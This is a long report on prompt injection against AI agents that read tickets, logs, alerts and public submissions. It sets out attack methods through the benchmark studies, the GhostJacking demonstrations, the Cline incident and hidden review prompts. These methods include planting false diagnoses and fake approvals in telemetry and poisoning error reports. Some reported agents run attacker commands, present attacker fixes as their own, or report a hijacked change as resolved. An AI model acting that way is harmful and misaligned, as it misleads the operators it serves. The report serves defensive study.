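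The shop can often avoid the question by having ordinary software check each refund against its rules before any money moves. This would catch refunds that break the rules, whether the agent was lenient or hijacked. It wouldn't help with refunds that the rules leave to the agent's judgment, such as goodwill payments to unhappy customers. Customers also have the most reason to argue for those refunds.

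### Incidents with real victims

The attacks on Supabase, Atlassian, Salesforce and Copilot Studio described above were all demonstrations. The researchers had permission or used their own test systems, and there is no public evidence that criminals stole customers' data in the same ways. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection.

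Counting entries in AI incident databases can overstate the number of real attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the Copilot and Agentforce flaws from April 2026 as direct harm and reports that attackers exploited them in practice. But it credits a security company, Capsule Security, with discovering the flaws and identifies no victim.

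In January 2024, the delivery company DPD turned off its AI customer service bot after customers found that it would swear at them on request. The incident embarrassed the company but did little other damage.

A more serious case involved Meta, which introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address on file. This let them receive the codes meant to verify the account owner's identity. Messages between hackers suggest that the method had worked for months.

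The incident had real victims, but it probably wasn't prompt injection. Changing the address would have been correct if the people asking had owned the accounts. The assistant seems to have interpreted the requests correctly but wrongly accepted that they came from the account owners. As with the refund, the attackers only needed the assistant to take an action it was authorized to take, not to reveal private data.

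The lack of known thefts through tickets and forms is only weak evidence that none has happened. In the Rovo demonstration, the employee saw a normal answer and no trace of the attack. With SalesBleed, the employee might have seen a message that the security controls had worked. A company could lose data this way and find out only if somebody later examined the outgoing traffic or recognised the stolen records elsewhere.

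## AI agents that read logs and alerts

When something breaks at Kettle & Crane, an engineer reads the log to find the cause and then fixes the problem. The shop could give both jobs to an AI agent. An outsider could then reach the agent without filing a ticket, because a failed request can be enough to put their text in the log.

### What an operations agent does

An operations agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems. It reads telemetry, the data that systems record about their own behaviour. Telemetry includes logs, metrics (measurements such as errors per minute) and traces (records of one request's path through all the programs that handle it). Monitoring software checks this data and raises an alert when something appears wrong.

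Suppose the shop's contact form starts failing on a Saturday night. Once the errors pass a set limit, an alert activates the agent. It requests the recent logs, checks the server's settings, and keeps looking until it has an explanation. Then it submits a diagnosis and a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, distinguish two ways of using such agents. A company can have an engineer read the recommendation and decide what to do, or it can let the agent, or a second agent, make the repair with nobody watching. ("AIOps" is the industry's name for AI in IT operations.)

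Text from an outsider can lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis. The agent might blame a software update for errors that an attacker caused, so the engineers lose time and the attacker stays unnoticed. The text can also lead the agent to make a harmful repair, such as turning off a security check. The two harms often occur together. Taking away the agent's power to make changes prevents it from making harmful repairs but doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis, which may still mislead the engineer who reads the agent's report.

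### A false explanation

In a paper presented at USENIX Security 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tested agents on a sample social network, online shop and hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their attack program, AIOpsDoom, could reach only the public side of the applications and had no information about their internal systems. It inserted text into the telemetry that gave a false but plausible cause for a fault and recommended a repair. The repair would have installed software from the attacker's own source, rolled a program back to a version with known flaws, or weakened a security setting.

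The researchers tried every combination five times, for 180 trials in total. In 162 of them (90%), the agent recommended the attacker's repair. GPT-4o did so in 96% of its trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. The attack worked in 49 of 60 trials on the hotel site, even though the site recorded very little that an outsider could influence and what it did record was badly garbled.

These figures count recommendations, which an engineer could still have rejected on review. The applications also had no real fault, and the attack itself caused the errors that set off the alert. An agent investigating a real failure would also find evidence of that failure, which might make it harder to mislead, but an attacker can choose a time when nothing else is failing. Both models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, are also old by now.

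### Why the agents believed it

An ordinary prompt injection is an instruction to the model to abandon its task and do something else. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of these on the social network, three times each, with one of the agents running GPT-4o. None worked, and in almost half the trials the agent recognised the text as malicious and could then recommend countermeasures. The false explanations had worked on the same agent in all 15 trials.

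The difference is that the agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and the false explanation supplies both, so the agent can accept it without departing from its instructions. Some agents strengthened the attacker's story. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not mentioned, and included it in its report. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

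Software that looks for prompt injection also performed poorly. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta flagged none of the false explanations, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%.

This attack falls between a lie and an injection, so a detector trained to find commands is likely to miss it. It looks more like a lie if we imagine that every statement in it is true, since the repair might then be right. But nobody at Kettle & Crane asked visitors to diagnose the web server. The agent gave the explanation weight because it appeared among the shop's own records, much as it might accept a false note that a manager had approved Nora's refund.

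### Hiding outsiders' text from the agent

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before the company starts using the agent, AIOpsShield submits a harmless marker through all the public pages and forms it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify where outsiders' text can end up. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, it creates a template that separates the company's text from the outsider's.

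When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's words with a label such as "User 12". The same words always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one username appears in fifty errors. Engineers can read the original log. With structured logging, the model could still read the visitor's words.

The three applications needed 228 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield, none succeeded. They also tested whether the missing text made the agent perform worse, using 36 runs with real faults and no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it.

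That check covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and neither was related to what a visitor typed. But a visitor's input can also cause a fault. For example, if an unusual character in Nora's name crashed the contact form, AIOpsShield would hide that character from the agent looking for the cause.

The researchers acknowledge that an attack could get through if the setup missed a place where outsiders' text can appear. They consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because the company knows its own software better than an attacker does. But the shop would presumably have to repeat the setup whenever a software update changed its log messages. AIOpsShield also doesn't stop attacks through the agent's other inputs, such as a malicious tool that somebody has connected to it. The method wouldn't suit support tickets either, because an agent has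 to read a customer's words to answer them.

### Misreading security logs

Security teams use language models to sort through records of suspicious activity, and an attacker may have written part of those records. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this problem with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing, and added text meant to make the model overlook the attacks. The model had to label each event, summarise it, or recommend a response. It had no tools, so it could give a wrong diagnosis or bad advice but couldn't change anything.

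With no defences, the added text succeeded 21% of the time for both labels and recommendations, and 38% for summaries. These are averages over four kinds of attack, and the most effective kind spoiled 96% of the summaries. Spoiled summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, and rarely called the event harmless outright. Checking the model's output only for a false "harmless" label would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures. The strongest defence, which restricted the model to fixed forms of answer, lowered the attacks' overall success rate from 27% to 12%.

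Explicit commands to disregard the evidence never worked when the model had to label events. Pandey and Bhujang had also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that such commands would succeed 92% of the time. Results from one generation of models can evidently be badly wrong for the next, and in this case they made the model look more vulnerable than it was.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report much higher success rates for attacks on three models in production use. Their benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of them hostile. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced the success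 rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

Two of Pandey and Bhujang's four kinds of attack rarely or never worked, which pulled their average down, and the two studies defined success differently. The gap between 83% and 27% therefore doesn't show that the production models were weaker than GPT-4o mini. Both studies found that defences greatly reduce successful attacks but don't stop them all. Even an 8% success rate matters if an attacker keeps trying, though each failed attempt also leaves another log entry for the security team to find.

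### Unapproved changes to a network

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a misled model would then choose a harmful action. Each scenario gave the model a task in running a computer network, a document such as a ticket or log excerpt, and a set of simulated tools. The model then chose one action. Changing the network's configuration without approval counted as unsafe, as did revealing its internal layout when the task didn't call for it.

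The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small enough to run on a company's own computers. Without defences, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. Attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time when the text openly gave orders, and 97.5% of the time when it made a plausible false claim, such as that somebody had already approved the change. A warning in the model's instructions reduced Llama's rate of unsafe actions from 59% to 4%, but Qwen's only from 96% to 64%, so a company can't assume a warning will work equally well after it changes models.

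Ordinary software did better than warnings. Blocking all configuration changes still let 5% of the attacks lead to an unsafe action, and it prevented the models from making any of the 30 changes the company had approved. Software that compared each proposed change with the company's approval records allowed all 30 and stopped every unsafe action.

That perfect score follows largely from the design, because no attack had a valid approval behind it and the study assumes that attackers can't alter the approval records. The software had to block 82.5% of what the models proposed in the attack trials, so the models were as easy to mislead as before. A company with such a check could still receive a wrong diagnosis from its agent. The success rates are weak evidence about the much larger models that a company would probably choose today, but the check on approvals doesn't depend on which model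 proposes the change.

### From 0% to 86%

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight larger models from seven companies in April 2026. The models acted as agents investigating faults in a cloud computing account. They could read records and issue commands, which Shah's software intercepted before they ran. The records came in five categories: application logs, error reports, software build output, records of account activity, and logs from small programs that run on demand.

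Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless records for comparison. Shah ran each attack five times on each model, for 160 trials per model, and repeated the test under three sets of instructions. The table gives results for agents whose instructions allowed them to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Issued the attacker's exact command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record |
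|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The models had the same records, tools and instructions, so the spread in results shows that the choice of model can make an enormous difference. The results also show that a model can read a hostile command in a log without carrying it out. Price and size are poor guides, since Sonnet did better on this measure than Opus, the larger model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so their results may not apply to current models.

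Sonnet's 0% counts only the attacker's exact command. Sonnet issued a different dangerous command in almost a fifth of the attack trials but never after a harmless record, so the hostile text probably still influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often with an attack as without one. Some of its mistakes may therefore have come from attempting repairs too readily, which is a risk even without an attack. Shah's software identified dangerous commands by pattern matching, which Shah calls brittle, so it may have misclassified some commands.

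Recognising an attack didn't reliably prevent harm either. Opus detected the hostile text in 80% of trials and Sonnet in 72%. Gemini once identified part of an attack as suspicious, removed that part and issued the rest of the command.

When agents were instructed to report their findings and not carry out repairs, Llama still issued the attacker's command in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2%. The instruction is a simple and effective precaution for most of the models. However, these rates count only issued commands, and an agent that follows the instruction could still recommend the attacker's repair to an engineer.

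A small fixed test can't show how a model will do against an attacker who keeps trying. Shah calculates that Sonnet's true rate is probably no higher than 2.3%, but this treats all 160 trials as independent when they were five repetitions of 32 texts. The same calculation with 32 trials gives a limit of about 11%. Even that limit applies only to texts like the ones Shah wrote, and a real attacker would write different ones.

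### A blocked request that still reached an agent

Four months later, researchers misled Sonnet 4.6 nine times out of ten. The security company Tenet presented the attack at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2026, in a set of demonstrations it called GhostJacking.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration involving Cloudflare, which provides firewalls for websites. The firewall blocked a hostile request and recorded it word for word. An analyst then asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent treated the attacker's text as a security finding and "repaired" it by changing the company's domain settings in a way that would have sent visitors and email to the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved.

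The firewall kept the request from reaching the web server, as intended, but stored the request's text in its records. Kirchner and colleagues had found the same weakness in pages that displayed blocked traffic to human staff. In Tenet's demonstration, the reader was an AI agent that could also change the domain's settings.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet demonstrated this with the coding agent Cursor, and that it also worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. LogJack's 0% and Tenet's 90% are compatible because the tests used different texts, agent software and requested changes, and Tenet was looking for an attack that worked. In a separate laboratory test, according to SecurityWeek, Tenet had one AI agent revise an attack until another agent accepted it.

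Two other demonstrations used services that collect error reports from companies' software. Websites often expose the keys that allow their pages to send these reports, so an outsider can send false ones. In the Datadog demonstration, a false report led Claude Code to run the attacker's program, which stole passwords for a company's cloud systems. In the Sentry demonstration, Seer, Sentry's AI agent for analysing errors, read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program.

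The Sentry case shows how a wrong diagnosis by one agent can become a harmful repair by another. Seer did not have to run anything. When its advice reached the coding agent, it seemed to come from Sentry and not from a stranger. A company that uses one agent to diagnose and another to repair could have the same problem if the second agent can't see where the first got its explanation. Tenet had already described attacks through Sentry's error reports in June and called them Agentjacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

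It is hard to say how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) says that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to this attack only if it has also connected an agent that can change its settings. SC Media gives a more direct figure, reporting that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500. Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, could see only part of how outside companies had set theirs up, so the true number might be well above 48 but still far below half of the Fortune 500.

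PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Tenet told the three companies about its findings in June. It says they fixed what they could before the talk but acknowledge a "design reality" that they cannot fix on their side. Cloudflare can't stop recording hostile requests without making its firewall less useful, and it doesn't decide which agents its customers connect or what those agents may change. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), expects the problem to extend well beyond these three services, to fraud alerts, mailboxes for reporting phishing, and support tickets.

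## AI agents that moderate content and sort public submissions

An attack on an operations agent succeeds when the agent changes something or an engineer acts on its report. A moderation agent decides, for example, whether to publish a review, and a favourable decision may be all the attacker wants. The log entries that made a model overlook an intrusion were written for a similar purpose.

### Attacking a verdict

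Suppose Kettle & Crane gives its review queue to an AI agent that can only publish or reject each review. A rival seller submits an advertisement for his own teapots as a review, which the shop's rules forbid. His attack succeeds if the wording gets the agent to publish the advertisement.

The seller could evade the agent by disguising the advertisement, for instance by misspelling his shop's name. Spammers have long done this to classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories and may not be able to follow instructions. He could also try prompt injection by adding a sentence that tells the agent to approve the review. This works only on a model that can mistake his text for an instruction. If the agent can also ban accounts, edit the website or run code, he could try to hijack it to use those powers, and he might not care what happens to his review.

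These attacks also differ in how likely a person is to notice them. According to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), an automated moderator on many platforms labels each post safe or unsafe and may pass uncertain cases to a human. A disguised advertisement might leave the moderator unsure and so reach a human reviewer, but an instruction that made the moderator confidently approve the post would prevent that review.

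A company can ask the model to justify its verdicts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models a written policy and a post, then asked for a decision, followed by the exact policy passages behind it. Ordinary software could check that those passages exist in the policy, which would catch a verdict based on a rule the submitter had invented, but not one where the model followed the submitter's instruction and then quoted a real rule.

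Some attackers want a post removed. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes laboratory attacks that made hateful posts pass moderation and harmless ones fail. If the shop's agent also read customers' complaints about reviews, the rival could use a complaint to try to get somebody else's review removed.

### A scam advertisement

There is little public evidence from moderation systems in real use. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest attempt, a web page that sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also held text that human visitors couldn't see, written for an AI system that reviews advertisements. The hidden text contained 24 separate attempts to win approval, and some of it claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement. As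 with Nora's false note about a manager's approval, the scammer was trying to pass off his own text as the reviewing company's.

Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world example of a prompt injection aimed at an AI ad reviewer. The page shows that a scammer thought such reviewers were worth attacking, but not that the attack worked. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad reviewer.

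Even the company that ran the checker would have difficulty confirming that hidden text caused an approval. Reviewers approve some scams that contain no hidden text, so the company would have to run the checker on the page again with the text removed and compare the verdicts. The scammer only needs to see whether the advertisement appears, and can submit another version if it's rejected, whereas someone attempting blind XSS often can't tell why nothing happened.

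In March 2026, Unit 42 published a breakdown of the injected text it had detected on web pages. The apparent aim was to get past AI moderation in 9.5% of cases, to produce irrelevant output in 28.6%, and to destroy data in 14.2%. A description of the accompanying chart gives 5.5% for moderation, but 9.5% is probably right because it brings the chart's total close to 100%. Unit 42 gives only percentages, so the number of attempts against moderators is unknown.

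### Research papers with hidden text

Researchers who submit a paper to a scientific conference also want a favourable verdict, and some reviewers use AI to assess papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) contained hidden text asking AI tools for a good review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) raised the count to 18. Ten papers only asked for praise, while three outlined the review in detail, including which minor weaknesses to mention.

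Lin treats 18 as a minimum. Authors could add the text to the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and a search of public preprints would miss those cases.

One author told Nikkei Asia that the text was meant to counter lazy reviewers who use AI, which many conferences ban. Lin replies that a genuine trap would reveal the use of AI without benefiting the author, whereas this text consistently favoured the paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the excuse. Its *Publication Ethics* compares such authors to someone who tries to bribe a reviewer, which is misconduct even though reviewers are forbidden to accept bribes.

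There is no public evidence that the hidden text got any of these papers accepted. In 2025, ICML found it in a handful of papers it had already accepted, but those papers might have been accepted without it, and ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. The conference was about a week away, so ICML didn't reject the papers, but it reported their authors to its board. An author quoted by Philosophy News says that another conference rejected a paper because it contained such text.

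Laboratory results show that the method can work, although some of the figures make it look more effective than it is. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that simple hidden instructions could produce acceptance scores of up to 100%. But many of the models already favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time, so hidden text could change fewer than 5% of their verdicts.

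Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* by measuring the effect on papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without hidden text. They tested 12 models on 898 papers. Hidden instructions raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to scores that would normally mean acceptance, though the effect varied sharply between model families. The reviewer's request may also matter, since hidden text made no difference in Lin's own test when the model had explicit instructions to write a negative or critical review.

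### The organisers' own hidden text

ICML's organisers later showed that hidden text could influence real reviews. For the 2026 conference, they added text to every submitted paper that was visible only to an AI and instructed it to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had all agreed not to use it.

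The reviewers' AI tools had therefore followed instructions that somebody else placed in the paper, and the reviewers had submitted the results. The true number is probably higher, because the method mainly catches people who give the whole paper to an AI and copy its answer. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models obeyed more than 80% of the time. The 795 reviews show that an author's hidden text could reach the AI and affect what it wrote, but not how often a dishonest author would succeed, because a model that adds a harmless phrase might still refuse to change its score.

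This hidden text did change verdicts, but through a human decision about the reviewers' conduct. ICML rejected 497 papers because each had an author who was nominated as a reviewer and broke the agreement.

### Instructions on ordinary web pages

In April 2026, Google published a survey of instructions written in web pages for any AI that read them. It searched for familiar phrases in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each match, and people checked the results.

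Google found several kinds of instruction:

- pranks, such as making an AI assistant change its tone
- requests to add useful context to a summary
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business
- attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that led them to a page that never finished loading
- a small number of attempts to steal data, and several to delete files from the user's computer

Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The archive also leaves out most social media, where many moderation systems are used.

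Prompt injections on web pages often fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and that models followed them less often when the input preserved the page's structure.

With most models, ICML's organisers had a success rate ten times higher than that of ordinary web pages. The tests used different models and requests, but the organisers had also designed their text for one task and tried it out beforehand. A scammer who wants an advertisement approved has more reason to do this than a blogger who pastes in a joke. The low success rate of ordinary web pages is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined submitter could succeed.

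### A warning that quotes an attack

Suppose Nora finds hidden instructions for AI assistants on another shop's website. She describes the problem in a review at Kettle & Crane and quotes the instructions so that other customers can recognise them. The moderation agent could mistakenly obey the quoted instructions or reject her review because it contains them.

Taken literally, the definition of indirect prompt injection covers Nora's review, because the review contains instructions and an AI reads them while working for the shop. But Nora is reporting instructions that somebody else wrote, and she doesn't want the agent to follow them. The definition works better if "instructions" means text that its author intends an AI to follow. The shop still has to guard against both cases, because an agent that obeys the instructions in her review makes the same error as one that obeys an attacker.

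The agent can't rely on quotation marks to tell the cases apart, because an attacker could present a working instruction as a warning. But the agent doesn't need to know Nora's motives. It could apply the shop's rules to the review as though none of the text were addressed to the agent, and publish the review if the rules allow. That is the right standard, even though current models can't meet it reliably.

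Publishing the review creates another problem, because other customers' AI assistants may read it. Unit 42 faced this with its own report, which shows much of the injected text as images. The report also opens with a notice instructing AI agents to treat the page as educational and ignore the commands in it. Although well meant, the notice is still an instruction from a web page, so an agent that obeys it is letting a stranger's text direct its behaviour. An attacker could write a similar notice.

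### The cost of false alarms

Many people have good reasons to quote injected instructions. Lin's article prints the hidden text from all 18 papers, and Nikkei Asia's headline quotes some of it. When Google first searched the web for injections, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, security articles and educational blog posts. An AI moderator that blocked every match would block much of the writing that warns people about the problem.

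Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 reviews, of which ten contain injections. A detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 reviews. About 11 of every 12 of the 109 flagged reviews are harmless. An employee could read them all in an afternoon. At the same rate, a platform with 100 million posts a day would have about a million false alarms a day, and might be tempted to let software reject flagged posts automatically.

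ICML was careful to avoid false accusations, since a researcher could lose a paper over one. Agarwal and colleagues chose the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, and put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A person still checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. Checking them all by hand was feasible because only several hundred reviews were flagged.

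The shop is also more likely to hear about submissions the agent wrongly blocked than about ones it wrongly approved. Nora may complain if her warning disappears, but a scammer won't report that his advertisement was approved. If the shop adjusts its detector in response to complaints, it may gradually let more attacks through without noticing.

### The flaw in Cline's issue sorter

An agent that sorts submissions can do much more damage if it has other powers. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of installations. Its developers work on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company added an AI agent on 21 December 2025 to read and sort new issues. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude.

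The agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the project's code and write on issues. But it could also run commands on the computer where it worked, and it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions of Cline. A hostile issue could therefore cause the agent to run an attacker's program, which could tamper with the stored files and eventually steal the publishing credentials.

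The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tested the injection only on a copy of the project, where Claude ran his program in every attempt (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He wrote to Cline several more times, got no substantive reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and later called its slow response unacceptable.

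### What an attacker did

On 17 February, someone used a stolen Cline credential to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, which they hadn't requested. The version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the release was unchanged, and the attacker delivered no malicious code. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute much more harmful software.

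Cline could have prevented this release even after the theft. When it replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

It is still unclear how the attacker got the credential. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses public GitHub records to show that an unknown account opened a hostile issue on Cline's real project on 28 January. Khan had not yet published his findings, but his test copy had been publicly visible, and the issue closely resembled his tests. Khan also noticed signs of tampering in Cline's publishing process between 31 January and 3 February.

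Bargury concludes with high confidence that the same person stole the credential through the agent and published the release, probably as a demonstration. This is the most likely explanation, but he worked from outside the company and couldn't recover the program the hostile issue was meant to run. Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder got in through the agent, though he considered that the most obvious route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used the agent.

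If Bargury is right, this is one of the few public incidents in which prompt injection against a company's own agent affected real users. The attacker did not care how the agent sorted the issue. A company that worried only about mislabelled bug reports might have overlooked that a stranger could use the agent to reach the software on its customers' computers.

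## Does the history of staff-tool attacks predict attacks on AI agents?

Blind XSS, Ticket Trick and Log4Shell all let outsiders borrow a company's access by sending it text. Attacks on AI agents look similar, but a language model works very differently from a browser or a logging library, so the resemblance could mislead. The older attacks are a good basis for a forecast only if this argument works:

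1. Text from strangers reaches readers with wide privileges.
2. Companies test their internal tools less than their public pages.
3. A reader that takes text as instructions lends its authority to whoever wrote the text.
4. AI agents in support, moderation and operations are readers of this kind.
5. So outsiders will reach privileged systems through AI agents.

A "reader" here can be an employee's browser, a logging library or a language model.

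### Strangers' text reaches privileged readers

In past attacks, both researchers and criminals reached staff tools through text that anyone could submit. Companies that want to hear from their customers have to accept text from them, and AI agents could soon be reading it too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents.

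It is doubtful that agents will need the same privileges as staff. Kettle & Crane gives its support worker access to every order because it trusts her and nobody can predict which order she will need. It could give an agent access to one order at a time, so companies could drop wide access when they install agents. Some have kept it. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant's account was exempt from the database's access rules, and Cline's issue sorter could run commands on the computer where it worked. But such access is probably less common than the published cases suggest, because researchers have good reason to pick agents with broad access, which make the most striking demonstrations.

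### Internal tools get less testing

The evidence that companies neglect their internal tools is circumstantial. Ticket Trick went unnoticed for years, and two of the operators that Kirchner and colleagues warned had to ask for a retest. Neither fact shows how much testing internal tools get.

AI agents may even reverse the pattern. Developers pay people to attack their models before and after release, on a scale that help-desk vendors are unlikely to match. But this testing mostly covers the model, and a shop that uses an agent also depends on the software that connects the model to its data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the connecting software of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make the assistant read a user's email, documents and calendar, because the assistant's software didn't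 check whether a click had come from the user. The attack didn't use customer-submitted content or mislead the language model, so a more resistant model wouldn't have stopped it.

The argument doesn't depend on this premise. Poor testing lets flaws last longer, but if every agent is susceptible to some degree, an outsider doesn't have to find an untested one.

### A misled reader lends its authority

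Mirasvit's help desk, Tymshare's compiler and the assistant in the Supabase demonstration each used its own access on behalf of an outsider who didn't have it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly.

An AI agent can be completely fooled and still do no harm if its authority to act depends on a check that the attacker can't influence. The approval check in *NetInjectBench*, for example, stopped every unsafe action without making the models any harder to mislead.

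Unlike a browser, a language model can sometimes judge whether a command makes sense in a support ticket. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the hostile text in 80% of trials. We can't tell from the older attacks how much this ability helps, so only tests of the models themselves can settle whether the argument from those attacks applies to agents.

### SQL injection and its remedy

The analogy with older attacks may be too hopeful, because those attacks had remedies and prompt injection may not. David C argues this by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw in how websites query their databases.

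SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose Kettle & Crane's website lets Nora look up an order by its number, and the shop's software pastes whatever she types into a prewritten SQL command. In an SQL injection attack, a dishonest customer types characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The database might then treat part of the entry as a new command and reveal or change other customers' records.

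Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The software sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

According to David C, SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against injection. A decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. But he doubts that a similar recovery would follow, because developers have no equivalent of a parameterised query for a language model. Tymshare could have repaired its compiler, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

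This is a serious objection to using the older attacks as a guide. Merchants could remove the flaw in Mirasvit's help desk by updating it, but they can't install an update that ends injection against an AI agent. They can only make injection less likely and limit the damage.

The contrast is weaker in practice than in principle, though. Output encoding is a reliable remedy for XSS, yet a 2026 record describes a version of osTicket that failed to make senders' names safe. A problem can also be manageable without a complete remedy. People have no firm boundary between data and instructions either, and shops still employ support workers whom a customer might manipulate. A model is riskier because attackers can often rehearse thousands of times on the same model that the company uses, which a swindler can't do with a support worker.

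### A public competition

Without a firm boundary, some attacks will probably succeed, but that alone doesn't show how many. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often attacks succeed in a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

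The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In each, a model had an ordinary task and the attacker could write in one place, much as a customer can write in a ticket. In 18 scenarios, the model used connected tools in areas such as online shopping and health care, and the attacker's text could appear in a message or review field. Another 15 involved programming. In the remaining eight, the model operated a graphical interface, such as a content moderation dashboard or an approval system.

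In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

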